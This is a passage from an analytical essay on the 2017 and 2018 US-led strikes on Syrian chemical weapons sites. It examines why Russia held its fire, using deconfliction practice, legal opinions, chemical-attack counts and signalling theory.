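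The allies did not strike other chemical weapons sites. "We could have gone to other places and done other things," McKenzie said, explaining that these three offered the best chance of sending a strong message without killing civilians. He would not say what share of the programme they represented. A White House official admitted the same day that Assad still had sarin, chlorine and munitions to deliver them (*Background Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Syria*, 2018). The Syrian government said the attack had injured six soldiers and three civilians, and reported no deaths.

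Leaving other sites alone meant Assad could use what remained, but it also made the attack look less like the start of a war. A government that intended to destroy Syria's ability to fight, or even all of its chemical weapons, would have had little reason to fire 76 missiles at three buildings in Damascus and then stop.

### "A one-time shot"

Trump began speaking on television at 9:01 pm and said that a combined operation was "now underway", according to Lawfare's *Transcript* (2018). McKenzie later said that all the missiles had landed within a minute or two of 9:00 pm, so the strike was almost over when Trump began. But Trump also said that the United States was "prepared to sustain this response" until Syria stopped using chemical agents, and for about the next hour nobody publicly corrected the impression that more missiles were coming.

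Mattis and Dunford then held their briefing, where the first question was whether the operation would continue. Mattis said that would depend on Assad, "but right now this is a one-time shot". Dunford confirmed that American forces had hit all their assigned targets and that "this wave of airstrikes is over". The president's remarks alone would have given a Russian officer good reason to keep his missile crews ready, but he could have stood them down after hearing the defence secretary.

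Reporters asked White the next morning how the two statements fitted together. She said the operative words were "at this time". Mattis had said "right now", but both phrases meant that no more strikes were planned and that any later strikes would depend on Assad's behaviour. White also said that the operation was not "an attempt to depose the Syrian regime" and that American policy in Syria had not changed.

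At the White House briefing that afternoon, an official offered another way to reconcile them, saying that Trump had meant a sustained campaign "using a variety of means", including diplomacy and economic pressure, with force if necessary. This was a fair reading of the speech, in which Trump had mentioned military, economic and diplomatic power together. Another official said that the administration did not want anyone to think it was responding to anything beyond the use of chemical weapons. But by then Trump had written "Mission Accomplished" on Twitter, and the next day Haley said that the United States was "locked and loaded" if Assad used chemical weapons again.

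French Foreign Minister Jean-Yves Le Drian said that no further strikes were planned but that France would intervene again if Syria crossed the same red line, according to Mediapart. He added that the attack had not been aimed at Assad's allies.

As in 2017, nobody explained exactly which offences would bring another strike, so Moscow could not tell. The White House officials listed several attacks since Khan Sheikhoun that they blamed on Assad, including chlorine in January 2018 and sarin in November 2017. Trump had not answered any of these with missiles. When a reporter asked Mattis whether a small chlorine attack would now be enough, he said only that the allies reviewed all the evidence and had no more attacks planned. White avoided the same question the next day.

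Trump's formal report to Congress on 15 April was even vaguer. He wrote that the United States would take "additional action, as necessary and appropriate, to further its important national interests", according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Report 20180415A* (2018). Presidents use such phrases in these reports to keep their options open, but the wording covers much more than punishing a chemical attack.

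The best evidence for Russia came in the following days, when no more missiles arrived. In *Five Takeaways on Donald Trump's Syria Attack*, the foreign policy analysts Sokolsky and Miller (2018) wrote on 14 April that the strikes would not change the balance on the battlefield. They meant this partly as a criticism, but it would have reassured Moscow more than anything else about the attack.

### Russia's response

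Russian air defence crews did not fire. When a reporter suggested on 14 April that the Russian systems had not been switched on, McKenzie clarified that he had said only that the Russians had not employed them. On 19 April he confirmed that the radars had been running and that the crews "did not choose to engage". He would not guess why, and said there had been no agreement with Russia about it.

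After the attack on Shayrat, Russian specialists had argued that their crews could not have stopped the missiles, which flew too low and too far away. That argument seems weaker for 2018, because the attack took place, as OSW noted, within the area that Russia's S-300 and S-400 systems covered. Tomahawks still fly low, and Barzeh and Him Shinshar are some way from Khmeimim, so the crews might have had trouble hitting many of the missiles, but they could certainly have tried. A simpler explanation for why they did not is that Gerasimov had threatened to act only if Russians were in danger, and the strike did not endanger any.

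Gerasimov's condition was useful to both governments because it allowed the Russians to hold their fire during Trump's strike without breaking their word. Had Russia adopted Zasypkin's version, its commanders would have had to shoot at everything or admit that they had been bluffing. A week later, Lavrov said that the Americans had not crossed Russia's red lines, which likewise explained to Russians why their forces had done nothing. He also said he was convinced that Putin and Trump would not allow an armed confrontation, according to The Moscow Times.

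McKenzie said the Syrians fired back with more than 40 surface-to-air missiles, most of them after the last allied missile had landed and many probably without guidance. He said none hit anything.

The Russian Defence Ministry said that Syria had shot down 71 of 103 missiles, according to Good Morning America. This is very hard to believe, because by the American count Syria fired too few interceptors to have done it even if every one had worked. The photographs of Barzeh don't settle the matter, since the 32 missiles that got through in the Russian account could also have flattened three buildings. The Pentagon's claim that all 105 weapons hit their targets should also be treated with a little caution, because its first figures for Shayrat had changed within a week. At the briefing on 19 April, a reporter read out a TASS story that Syria had handed Russia two unexploded American cruise missiles,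 and McKenzie said he had not heard this. If the story was true, the Pentagon was wrong about two missiles, which is a much smaller error than the Russian figure would still contain.

The inflated figure may have helped by giving Russia less reason to retaliate. If Syrian crews with old Soviet equipment had stopped most of the attack, as Moscow claimed, then Russia had not failed to protect its client.

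In a statement that his diplomats later circulated at the United Nations, Putin called the strike "an act of aggression against a sovereign state", committed without the Security Council's approval (Russian Mission to the UN's *Statement by the President of Russia, Vladimir Putin* (2018)). The Council met on 14 April at Russia's request. Three members voted for Russia's draft resolution condemning the attack, according to *Trump Orders Strikes On Syria Aimed At Stopping Chemical Weapons*. The resolution needed nine votes, and the three countries that had carried out the attack could each veto it, so Russia could not have expected it to pass. Russia used the meeting to object in public without using force.

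Lavrov also hinted that Russia might supply Assad with S-300 air defence missiles. According to RFE/RL, he said that Russia had promised about ten years earlier not to do so but no longer had that "moral obligation". Supplying the missiles could make any further strike more dangerous.

The deconfliction line stayed in use. McKenzie said that the two militaries had talked frequently before the attack and routinely after it. In 2017 Russia had suspended the memorandum within hours of the strike. A year later it seems to have seen less point in doing so, perhaps because it judged that the first suspension had little effect.

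### The Justice Department's opinion

Congress had not authorised either strike on Assad's government. Its earlier votes covered the war against the Islamic State, and the administration did not claim they extended to Syria's chemical weapons. Trump relied on his powers under Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. His lawyers had to explain why firing 85 missiles at another country was not war, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

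The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the president on the law, had approved the strikes before they happened. On 31 May 2018 its head, Steven Engel, set out the reasons in writing in *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018).

Engel applied a two-part test. The first part requires that the president could reasonably conclude that the action serves important national interests. Engel accepted three that Trump had named: stability in the region, relief of a humanitarian disaster, and deterring the use and spread of chemical weapons. He acknowledged that he knew of no president before Trump who had used the third interest to justify force under American law.

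The second part is whether the "anticipated nature, scope, and duration" of the fighting would amount to a war. Engel wrote that this normally requires long and substantial combat that puts American troops at significant risk. He noted that the United States had sent no ground troops and that its aircraft had not entered Syrian airspace. It had attacked three sites for one purpose, without trying to change the government, and the attack had lasted a few minutes. Engel wrongly wrote that the United States had launched all 105 missiles from ships, but the mistake did not affect his argument.

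Engel also considered how Russia or Iran might respond, since even a very short attack could start a long war. Officials had advised his office that escalation was unlikely. He agreed, citing, among other things, the choice of targets away from Russian soldiers and the use of the deconfliction channels. The precautions that protected Russians therefore also helped make the strike legal under American law. A president who wants to act without Congress has a reason to keep an attack short and narrow and to talk to the other side's patron, even if he cares little about reassuring it.

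It is less clear how strong a reason this was. Engel wrote that the strike "fell far short" of operations that earlier presidents had carried out without a vote in Congress. His office had approved a plan to send 20,000 troops to Bosnia in 1995, after a no-fly zone had been enforced there for two years. It had also approved the 2011 campaign over Libya, in which the American-led force used more than 600 missiles and guided bombs in a little over a week. By that standard, Trump could have ordered an attack several times larger and still met the legal test. The test would have mattered more for the largest option that Mattis reportedly offered, because it is difficult to see how a lawyer could have called escalation unlikely if the plan included bombing Russian air defences.

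Mattis wanted Congress to vote even on a strike this small. According to Cooper, he urged Trump to go to Congress first because he believed that military operations need public support, but Trump overruled him. On 19 April, a reporter asked White whether Mattis had argued for a smaller strike because a bigger one might have needed congressional approval. She replied that his advice was confidential.

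Barbara Lee, a Democratic congresswoman from California, called the strikes "illegal" and said Congress had to check the power of "any president" to wage war. Engel's opinion gives her some good arguments. Its test depends on what the president expects to happen, and the people who judge whether his expectation is reasonable work for him. The test also gives so much weight to the danger to American troops that an attack with long-range missiles will nearly always pass, however much harm it does to people on the ground. And a president could repeat small strikes for years, each too brief to count as a war. Engel defended his view by citing more than two centuries in which presidents had used force without asking Congress, and Congress had mostly let them. Congress can also refuse to pay for a war, but it can't vote quickly enough to stop a strike that lasts two minutes.

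A vote in Congress might even have made the strike's limits more believable to Russia. Congress could have authorised one attack on chemical weapons sites and nothing else, and the Russians could have read the text before the attack, whereas they could not read Engel's opinion until weeks after it. But a debate takes time. When Obama asked Congress for a vote in 2013, Russia used the delay to negotiate, and that strike never happened.

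## After April 2018: Russian restraint, Syrian conduct and the fate of the channel

The United States never again attacked Assad over chemical weapons before his government fell in December 2024. American forces kept bombing the Islamic State and sometimes hit Iranian-backed militias, but neither the 2017 nor the 2018 missile strike began a war for regime change.

In September 2019 the State Department concluded that Assad's forces had used chlorine in Latakia province that May. Mattis had declined in 2017 to exclude chlorine from the American condition for striking again, so the finding could have justified a third strike, but the United States did not launch one. This must have reassured Moscow, and probably Assad too.

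The policy was narrower than the president had wanted. Trump told Fox News in September 2020 that he would have liked to kill Assad and that Mattis had opposed it. The United States kept to its stated aims, but this seems to have depended partly on who was defence secretary.

Russia kept its response to the second strike mostly diplomatic. Lavrov complained that the missiles had also "bombed the talks in Geneva" (the UN peace talks), according to VOA's *Lavrov Says US, Allies Avoided 'Red Lines' in Syria Strikes* (2018).

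### Chemical attacks before and after the strikes

The most detailed public count comes from Schneider and Lütkefend's *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin. They reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks and accepted 336. They blamed about 98% of those on the government and the rest on the Islamic State. Their annex gives a date and place for each attack, so readers can count the government's attacks before and after the two strikes.

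| Period | Government attacks | Listed as sarin | In Aleppo province |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the Shayrat strike (7 April 2016 to 6 April 2017) | 62 | 6 | 33 |
| Shayrat strike to Douma (7 April 2017 to 7 April 2018) | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| After Douma (8 April 2018 to mid-January 2019) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chemical attacks fell by a third after the strike on Shayrat, but the whole fall was in Aleppo province. The government had captured Aleppo city in December 2016, nearly four months before the strike, and had little reason to gas it afterwards. Outside the province, attacks rose from 29 to 40.

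Any lull after the April 2017 strike was short. Two attacks have the same date as the strike, four more followed before the end of the month, and the next was on 22 June. The government carried out 21 attacks in 2018 up to and including Douma, compared with 16 in 2017 up to and including Khan Sheikhoun. Most of the 2018 attacks were part of its campaign against Eastern Ghouta, the rebel-held suburbs of Damascus.

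The record of sarin attacks is the best evidence that the first strike worked. The annex lists six sarin attacks in the year before the strike and none in the year after. But it lists the agent as unknown for 16 of the 41 later attacks. One of these was at Harasta, near Damascus, on 18 November 2017, and White House officials later accused Assad of using sarin that month. Still, no attack in that year resembled Khan Sheikhoun, so Assad may well have decided that he could still use chlorine openly but that sarin was too dangerous.

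Schneider and Lütkefend concluded that the United States and its allies had restored deterrence after each strike. Their list of attacks supports this for the first strike only if they meant deterrence of sarin alone. They have a better case for the second, although they wrote only ten months after it. By May 2020, GPPi had raised its total by 13, to 349 confirmed attacks. Some of the 13 may be older attacks that researchers confirmed later. Even if all of them happened after the second strike, that would be about one every two months, compared with more than three a month in the year before it.

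The fighting had also moved away from Damascus by then. More than a third of all the chemical attacks in the 2019 study were in and around the city, where the government had no rebels left to fight after the spring of 2018. The government was also running out of the helicopters it used to drop chlorine. By July 2018 only 10 to 15 of its 51 Mi-8 and Mi-17 transport helicopters still worked, according to an IHS Jane's estimate cited in the study.

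But the government fought major offensives in Idlib in 2019 and early 2020, the sort of campaign in which it had used chlorine before. During the rebel offensive there in spring 2015, it carried out 58 chlorine attacks in four months. Something was holding the government back by 2019. Fear of a third American strike is a plausible part of the explanation, and Russian pressure on Assad may be another, though there is little public evidence of such pressure.

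### What the OPCW found at Douma

The allies struck before international inspectors had reached Douma. VOA reported that the inspectors were still waiting to get in six days after the strike. Syria and Russia denied that anyone had used chemical weapons there.

On 1 March 2019, an OPCW fact-finding mission reported on the attack. A second OPCW team, assigned to identify those responsible, investigated from January 2021 to December 2022, according to a statement by the director-general (OPCW, 2023). In its report, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on two apartment buildings, killing 43 people whom the investigators could name (OPCW, 2023). The helicopter belonged to the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian military unit.

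The inspectors eventually supported the main American accusation, but it took them almost five years. A government that wants to punish an attack with a quick strike cannot wait for a finding of this kind, so it has to ask its target's patron to trust its intelligence.

### Why a small strike may not deter

Douma's rebels surrendered on 8 April 2018, the day after the chlorine attack and six days before the missile strikes. Shelling and siege had already weakened the town, and chlorine made up a tiny share of what the government fired at Eastern Ghouta, where first responders counted 19 chlorine attacks and more than 23,000 projectiles. But a member of the town's negotiating committee told Schneider and Lütkefend that fear of another gas attack had increased the pressure to surrender. A rebel from another group said chemical weapons had "settled the equation in favor of the regime".

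Assad therefore gained the last rebel-held town in Eastern Ghouta and lost some buildings and equipment at three sites. He could also expect most attacks to go unpunished. The annex lists 38 government attacks between the day after the Shayrat strike and the attack on Douma, and the United States did not respond to any of them with missiles. Chlorine usually kills few people, which kept most attacks out of the news. Medical workers and first responders recorded 188 deaths from chlorine over the whole war, but treated more than 5,000 people injured by it.

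To deter Assad more strongly, the United States could have destroyed something he needed to win the war. Schneider and Lütkefend recommended striking his helicopters, because the same aircraft dropped chlorine and ordinary barrel bombs. So few were still flying that one successful salvo might have stopped most of both kinds of attack. They thought this could slow Assad's victory without causing his government to collapse.

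Russia might not have seen it that way, because the helicopters were helping its client to win. An attack on them would have looked more like the start of an air campaign than an attack on a laboratory did. According to the study, the strikes of 2017 and 2018 showed that the United States could easily contain the risk of escalation. But those strikes are weak evidence of how Russia would respond to a more damaging attack, since its calm may have depended on how little they hurt its client.

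The study advised giving Russia enough notice to move its people away from the targets, but if the Russians passed the warning on, the helicopters could be in the air within minutes.

The study also suggested sparing the units responsible for an attack, because Russian advisers worked inside some of them, including the Tiger Forces. The Russian presence thus gave some protection from American missiles to the Tiger Forces, which the OPCW later held responsible for the Douma attack. Syria had used the Russian presence in the same way in 2017, when it moved its jets to Khmeimim after the strike on Shayrat.

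Another way to deter Assad would have been to respond to more of his chemical attacks. Each strike could have been as small as the one on Shayrat airbase, which was back in use within a day, and more frequent strikes would have made punishment more certain. But Assad's forces used chemical weapons about three times a month, so responding to even a quarter of the attacks would have meant striking Syria almost every month, which Russia would have had good reason to call a war.

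Moscow wanted to see that the strike would not change the course of the war, but Assad had little reason to fear such a limited strike. A small strike can still deter if it makes the threat of a larger one believable. This may have happened after April 2018, though the same threat would also have worried Russia.

### The weapons that survived

In March and April 2025, a few months after Assad fell, inspectors visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The sites included important facilities of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the government agency central to the weapons programme.

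Most of what the inspectors have reported since concerns weapons and materials elsewhere. The OPCW said that by May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and thought Assad's government should perhaps have declared at least four of them. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Another 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area, and the Syrian army was investigating. Inspectors had raised 26 questions about Syria's original declaration since 2014, and 19 remained open.

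The undeclared munitions they found that month included rockets of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in September that in June Syria's new government had declared another production facility and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents. The American delegate said at the same meeting that the munitions awaiting destruction were empty M4000 bombs (the model used at Khan Sheikhoun) and Volcano rockets.

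According to *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), 42 bombs were destroyed in August, and Syria announced in late November that it had destroyed a first chemical rocket or missile.

Bombs like those used at Khan Sheikhoun therefore survived both the 2017 strike, which punished that attack, and the 2018 strike, which targeted the chemical programme. The casings found were empty, so they do not prove that Assad could have resumed sarin attacks at will. But Israel bombed known chemical stockpiles after Assad fell, Flatoff reports, so Assad probably had larger stockpiles in 2018 than inspectors can find now.

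### The loss of the Il-20

Israel had its own deconfliction line with the Russians in Syria, where it regularly bombed Iranian forces and arms shipments to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia. On the night of 17 September 2018, four Israeli F-16s attacked a site in Latakia province, not far from Khmeimim. Syrian crews fired at them with S-200 missiles, an old Soviet system, and hit a Russian Il-20 surveillance plane that was returning to base, killing all 15 people on board.

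The Russian Defence Ministry said that Israel had called less than a minute before the attack, too late to get the Il-20, a slow propeller plane, to safety. It also said that the Israeli caller had placed the target in northern Syria when it was in the west, and that the Israeli pilots had used the Il-20 as cover. Israeli officers said that they had given more than a minute's notice, but did not publish the time of the call. They denied that the pilots had hidden behind the plane, said that the Israeli jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the Syrians fired the missile that brought it down, and blamed the Syrian crews for firing without checking what was in the sky.

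The length of the warning may have mattered less than Russia suggested. By the ministry's own later timeline, the missile hit the Il-20 more than twenty minutes after the call. More notice, and the right location, would have let Russian controllers move the plane before the shooting started. But they also needed a way to stop Syrian crews from firing at it, and neither the Israeli line nor the American one reached those crews. Weiss and Ng call the downing inadvertent.

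The Americans had run a similar risk in April 2018, when Syrian crews fired dozens of missiles while a Russian radar plane was in the air. If one had hit the plane, the strike would have led to Russian deaths even though it had carefully avoided every Russian on the ground, and Gerasimov would have had to decide whether his threat applied.

Putin at first blamed a chain of tragic accidents. A week later, Shoigu announced that Russia would give Syria S-300 air defence missiles within two weeks, connect Syrian air defence posts to an automated control system and jam aircraft attacking Syria from over the Mediterranean. The control system addressed the accident most directly, because it would help Syrian crews recognise Russian planes. The S-300s were more a response to Israel. After the American strike in April, Lavrov had hinted that Russia might supply them, but Moscow did so only after 15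 Russians were killed.

Israel had a reason to call late, since weapons parts in a convoy or warehouse can be moved if word gets out. Calling late gained it a few minutes of surprise, but also meant its pilots had to plan for better air defences on every later raid. Israel kept raiding, and the S-300s seldom if ever fired at its aircraft. An attacker planning a single strike might accept better air defences afterwards more easily than Israel could, but it would also have less need for surprise if its targets were buildings.

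### The line after 2018

In early September 2018, about two weeks before the loss of the Il-20, Russia warned over the American line that it and the Syrian army were planning to attack militants inside the protected zone around al-Tanf. It sent the same warning in writing to Funk, the coalition commander. Weiss and Ng report that US Marines were holding live-fire exercises at the base within days, and that Votel made a well-publicised visit in October. The joint attack did not take place. As in 2017, the Americans used the call to learn what Russia was threatening and relied on their troops to deter it.

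The line was still working in March 2019, when Weiss and Ng published their study, and it stayed open even when relations between the two governments became much worse. But Russian forces continued to harass American ones. In August 2020 a Russian vehicle rammed an American one in north-eastern Syria and injured several soldiers, and in July 2023 a Russian jet damaged an American drone with a flare.

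The two militaries kept talking about Syria even after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That June, Russia told the Americans over the line that it was about to bomb a rebel position near al-Tanf, then bombed it without hurting any Americans. Russia had bombed the same outpost without warning in 2016. In March 2022 they also opened a separate line for the war in Ukraine, although Weiss and Ng had found the Kremlin reluctant to set up such arrangements outside Syria.

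The Pentagon said that the Syrian line was open in early December 2024, as the rebels advanced on Damascus. Assad's fall then removed most of the need for it, because Russia was no longer using its air power to defend a government that the United States might want to punish. Russian forces stayed on at Khmeimim in smaller numbers, so the United States could still contact them there, but it is unclear whether the two sides were still using the line in late 2026.

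## Which features made the limited aims believable

Russia held its fire during both missile strikes, but that does not show that its leaders believed the United States had limited aims. What Putin and his generals thought on those two nights is not public. We can still ask what a sensible Russian officer should have concluded from each American action, and whether that conclusion best explains Russia's restraint.

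Russian commanders had a few minutes to decide whether to shoot at the missiles, or at the ships and aircraft that had fired them. Moscow then had several days to judge whether a war to overthrow Assad had begun. Some of the best evidence of limited aims arrived only after the missiles had landed, so it could help only with Moscow's decision.

### Why words alone prove little

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, Schelling argued that every threat needs an assurance to go with it. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a choice only if he believes that stopping will keep him safe. If he expects to be shot anyway, he may as well shoot first.

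Schelling thought such assurances were easiest to believe from someone standing guard, because every quiet day confirms them, and much harder to believe from someone already advancing, because nobody can see where he means to stop. His example was an imaginary Western force sent to relieve Budapest during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. If the Soviets had given way there, they could not have known whether the force would go on to take the rest of Hungary, or what it would do after that. Its commanders would have had to design the operation so that its limit was visible, and give verbal assurances as well.

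Whatever a state does to make its threats more believable tends to make its promise to stop less believable. Pauly (2025) calls this the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion*. Governments pay much more attention to the threats. Pauly counted, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances in American national security strategy documents published since 1987.

Pauly distinguishes a conditional promise ("If you comply, I will not carry out my threat") from an unconditional one ("I mean you no harm"). In Syria, the United States had to make the conditional promise to Assad and the unconditional one to Russia. Russia also had to believe the promise to Assad, because it had come to Syria to keep him in power. Pauly's theory covers only the conditional promise, so it fits Assad's case better than Russia's.

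American power made the limited aims harder to believe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) describes a study that asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a dispute in which China was making demands of the United States. When the scenario made China more powerful, people found its threats more believable and its promises of restraint less believable. A history of Chinese restraint made the promises more believable. The participants were members of the public imagining a crisis, but Russian generals had at least as much reason to worry about a stronger opponent's promises.

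Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the usual explanation of why statements do so little. Applied to Syria, the argument is that if Russia stood aside whenever Washington called a strike limited, a president who secretly planned to overthrow Assad would call his strike limited too. Russia can work this out, so it should learn nothing from the statement. Fearon's example is July 1914, when Russian officials told Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. Russia meant it, but German leaders discounted the warning because they expected Russia to give it whether or not it would fight. The German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

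Fearon concluded that a signal is informative only if it is costly in a way that might deter a state with different intentions from sending it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) later described two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by making commitments that their own public will punish them for breaking.

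Fearon was mostly writing about governments that want to prove they will fight. The United States had done that by firing, but it also had to convince Russia that it would stop. Mobilising more troops would have shown resolve but alarmed Russia. The expense of the strike wasn't evidence of limited aims either, since a president planning a long war would pay for 59 missiles as readily as one planning a single salvo. The useful signals were steps that would mainly hurt an attacker with wider aims, such as giving up surprise or allowing the enemy time to recover.

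### A worked example

To use invented numbers, suppose Russian leaders think there is a 30% chance that a coming strike will open a wider campaign. American officers then telephone to warn them. An attacker with limited aims would give this warning 90% of the time, but one with wider aims would give it only 30% of the time, because it needs surprise more.

If there were 1,000 such crises, the attacker might have limited aims in 700 of them and give a warning in 630 of those. In the other 300 it would have wider aims, and it would give a warning in 90 of those. Russia would then receive 720 warnings, 90 of them before a wider campaign, so the chance of a wider campaign after a warning would be 12.5%.

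Then a day passes without a second wave. Suppose this happens 95% of the time if the attacker has limited aims and 20% of the time if it has wider ones. About 599 of the 630 attackers with limited aims still fit the evidence, but only 18 of the 90 with wider aims do. The chance of a wider campaign is now about 3%.

A statement that both kinds of attacker would always make doesn't help Russia tell them apart. All 1,000 attackers would make it, including the 300 planning a wider campaign, so Russia's estimate of the chance of a wider campaign would stay at 30%.

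The lack of a warning is also evidence. In the same example, 70 attackers with limited aims and 210 with wider aims would strike without calling. If Russia heard nothing, it should raise its estimate of the chance of wider aims from 30% to 75%. After a quiet day, it should still put that chance at about 39%.

The calculation also assumes that, among attackers with wider aims, those that give a warning are no more likely to pause for a day than those that do not. But an attacker might do both to keep the Russians calm while it prepares the next wave. If 60% of the attackers with wider aims that gave a warning would also pause for a day, the final estimate would be about 8%, not 3%.

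### The strikes and clashes compared

The table covers the main attacks by the United States or its coalition on Assad's side. It has no column for the deconfliction line because the line was working throughout.

| Episode | Attackers | Told Russia first? | Clear of Russians? | Target tied to an offence? | Over quickly? | Stated limits? | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deir ez-Zor, September 2016 | US, Britain, Denmark, Australia | Yes, with the wrong location | None reported hurt | No, a mistake | Stopped once Russia got through | Called it a mistake | Telephoned to stop it |
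| Shayrat, April 2017 | US | Yes, reportedly naming the base | Yes | Yes | One salvo | Yes | Held fire, suspended the memorandum |
| Columns near al-Tanf, May and June 2017 | US-led coalition | Yes | None reported hurt | Yes, entering the zone | Several short attacks | Yes | Apparently tried to turn a column back |
| Su-22, June 2017 | US | Only about the ground fighting | Yes | Yes, bombing near the SDF | One aircraft | Called it defence of partners | Suspended the memorandum, threatened to track aircraft |
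| Conoco plant, February 2018 | US | Yes, during the attack | No, killed Russian mercenaries | Yes, attacking an outpost | About three hours | Yes | Disowned the mercenaries |
| Three chemical sites, April 2018 | US, Britain, France | Airspace only, according to Dunford | Yes | Yes | One salvo | Yes | Held fire, kept using the line |

Russia did not respond to any of these attacks with force, so comparing them cannot show which feature led to its restraint. At most, the comparison can show that some features were not necessary for it.

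Russia's political response did vary. It suspended the memorandum after Shayrat, when the US warning had been clearest, but not in April 2018, when it had been vaguest. Advance notice does not seem to have won the Americans much goodwill.

### Warning, distance and the telephone

Daily use of the deconfliction line was weak evidence that American aims were limited, since an attacker planning a long war would also want to avoid hitting Russians by accident. But it made the other precautions possible, because an officer who called with a warning could reach someone who knew how such calls worked and was used to taking them seriously.

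Advance notice was better evidence of limited aims, at least in 2017, when the Americans gave up some surprise by giving it. But a government starting an air war might also have warned Russia, to avoid fighting it on the opening night. Warning Russia about a strike on one base also did not commit the United States to sparing others.

According to Dunford, the Russians got no such warning in 2018. On the invented numbers above, the lack of a warning should have convinced them that a wider campaign was likely, but they held their fire, as they had the year before.

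One possible explanation is that the Russians did not expect a warning, since none of their people were thought to be at the targets and Trump had already given up surprise on Twitter. Another is that Russia's restraint did not depend much on what it believed about American aims.

Keeping the strikes away from Russian forces was the precaution most directly tied to Moscow's threats, but it gave less evidence of what the allies planned for Assad. Still, a bombing campaign lasting months would eventually have required the allies to deal with the Russian air defences in their way. By leaving those defences alone, they ruled out at least that kind of wider war for the time being.

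### Targets and stopping

Because the targets were connected with the offence, Russia could tell what the Americans were angry about. In 1964 the United States bombed North Vietnamese naval bases in reprisal for alleged attacks on an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. Schelling praised those raids, according to an essay in the New Statesman (2024), as "appropriate" because they hit facilities connected with the alleged attack, and "neat" because they did not spread over several days and many kinds of target. The 2017 strike on Shayrat fits this description closely. The 2018 strikes fit it too, though the laboratory and storage sites that the allies hit were connected with the weapons programme and not with the helicopters over Douma.

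This choice of targets also separated the use of chemical weapons from Washington's other complaints, which included Assad's barrel bombs, his Iranian allies and his remaining in office. Pauly recommends that governments with several demands separate them in this way, because a target that faces the same punishment over all of them gains nothing by giving way on one. On the night of the 2018 strike, Mattis said, "We were not out to expand this," according to the Department of Defense transcript.

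The targets the United States spared were better evidence of its limited aims than the ones it hit. Any attacker might have bombed the hangars at Shayrat, but one planning to ground the Syrian air force would hardly have left the runway intact and ignored the other airfields. Schelling advised building the limit into the action itself, and a Russian officer with satellite photographs could have checked this limit by the next afternoon.

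The Tonkin raids are also the best warning against inferring limited aims from a fitting target, because they were a single operation against such a target and a much wider war followed. According to the New Statesman, the attack that prompted part of the reprisal had not happened as alleged, so the North Vietnamese could not understand what message the United States meant to send. The raids also set a precedent for later ones and won support for them in Congress. Within seven months the United States was bombing North Vietnam continuously.

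The Americans may have meant what they said in August 1964. Schelling warned that starting to use force disturbs the situation and tempts a government to change its aims halfway through, and Pauly similarly argues that governments do not always know their own future intentions. A costly signal can show at most what an attacker wants now, so the Russians still had to worry about what Trump would want after the next gas attack.

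Stopping is the strongest evidence of limited aims, because an attacker with wider aims loses a great deal by pausing after one salvo. The defenders can use the pause to repair their radars, scatter their aircraft and bring in more missiles. In 2018 Dunford confirmed that the attack was over and added, "That's why we're out here speaking to you now." He was reporting something that had already happened, so the Russians could check part of it on their own radar. They could not check Trump's speech in the same way, because he began it as the missiles were landing.

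Stopping comes too late to help an air defence crew decide whether to fire at the first missiles, and it lets the other side decide whether to continue. In January 2020, after the Americans killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, Iran fired about a dozen ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. The base commanders had received a warning, the troops took shelter, and the United States did not respond. In April 2024 Iran launched some 320 drones and missiles at Israel and told the Security Council that it considered the matter concluded, but Israel promised a "significant, powerful response". The New Statesman essay argues that what a strike communicates depends on how much damage it does, since a strike that does little harm looks timid and one that does a lot can start a larger conflict.

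### Statements, allies and past conduct

American statements of purpose were the weakest evidence, for the reason Fearon gave, and they contradicted each other after both strikes. When a reporter asked Mattis whether any of the 2018 strikes were meant to kill Assad, he came close to denying it, saying that the targets were chosen to set back Syria's ability to make chemical weapons.

The statements still had some value. Fearon notes that talk can affect some kinds of bargaining even when lying carries no penalty, and Washington and Moscow both wanted to avoid fighting each other. The statements also gave the Russians an explanation of the strike that they could check against the damage. Silence would have been alarming, because any government with limited aims would say so. Refusing to say so would have been much stronger evidence of a wider war than the statement was of a limited one.

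Having allies could have made the limited aims either more or less believable. A coalition that agrees to strike three buildings may find it hard to agree on a war, and Macron said he had argued for the narrow target list. But Pauly points out that every additional attacker is another one that might not stop. In 1757, for example, a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in colonial New York, surrendered to a French general on agreed terms. France's Native American allies, who felt cheated of the plunder they had fought for, then attacked the retreating column, and the French lost control.

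In April 2018 Britain was also in a dispute with Russia over the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England the month before. A reporter asked whether this had affected Britain's decision to join the strike, and Dunford left the question for the British government to answer. Russia could therefore have suspected Britain of a motive unrelated to chlorine. But Britain and France could not have overthrown Assad without the Americans. Russia also held its fire in 2017, when the United States acted alone, so the presence of allies was clearly not necessary for Russian restraint.

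Past conduct probably mattered more. Schelling thought that an attacking state could make its assurances believable only through a long record of keeping them. By April 2018 the United States had a short record: it had struck Shayrat, said it would stop, and stopped for a year, even though Assad went on using chlorine. Russian generals could use that example to judge what Mattis meant by "a one-time shot".

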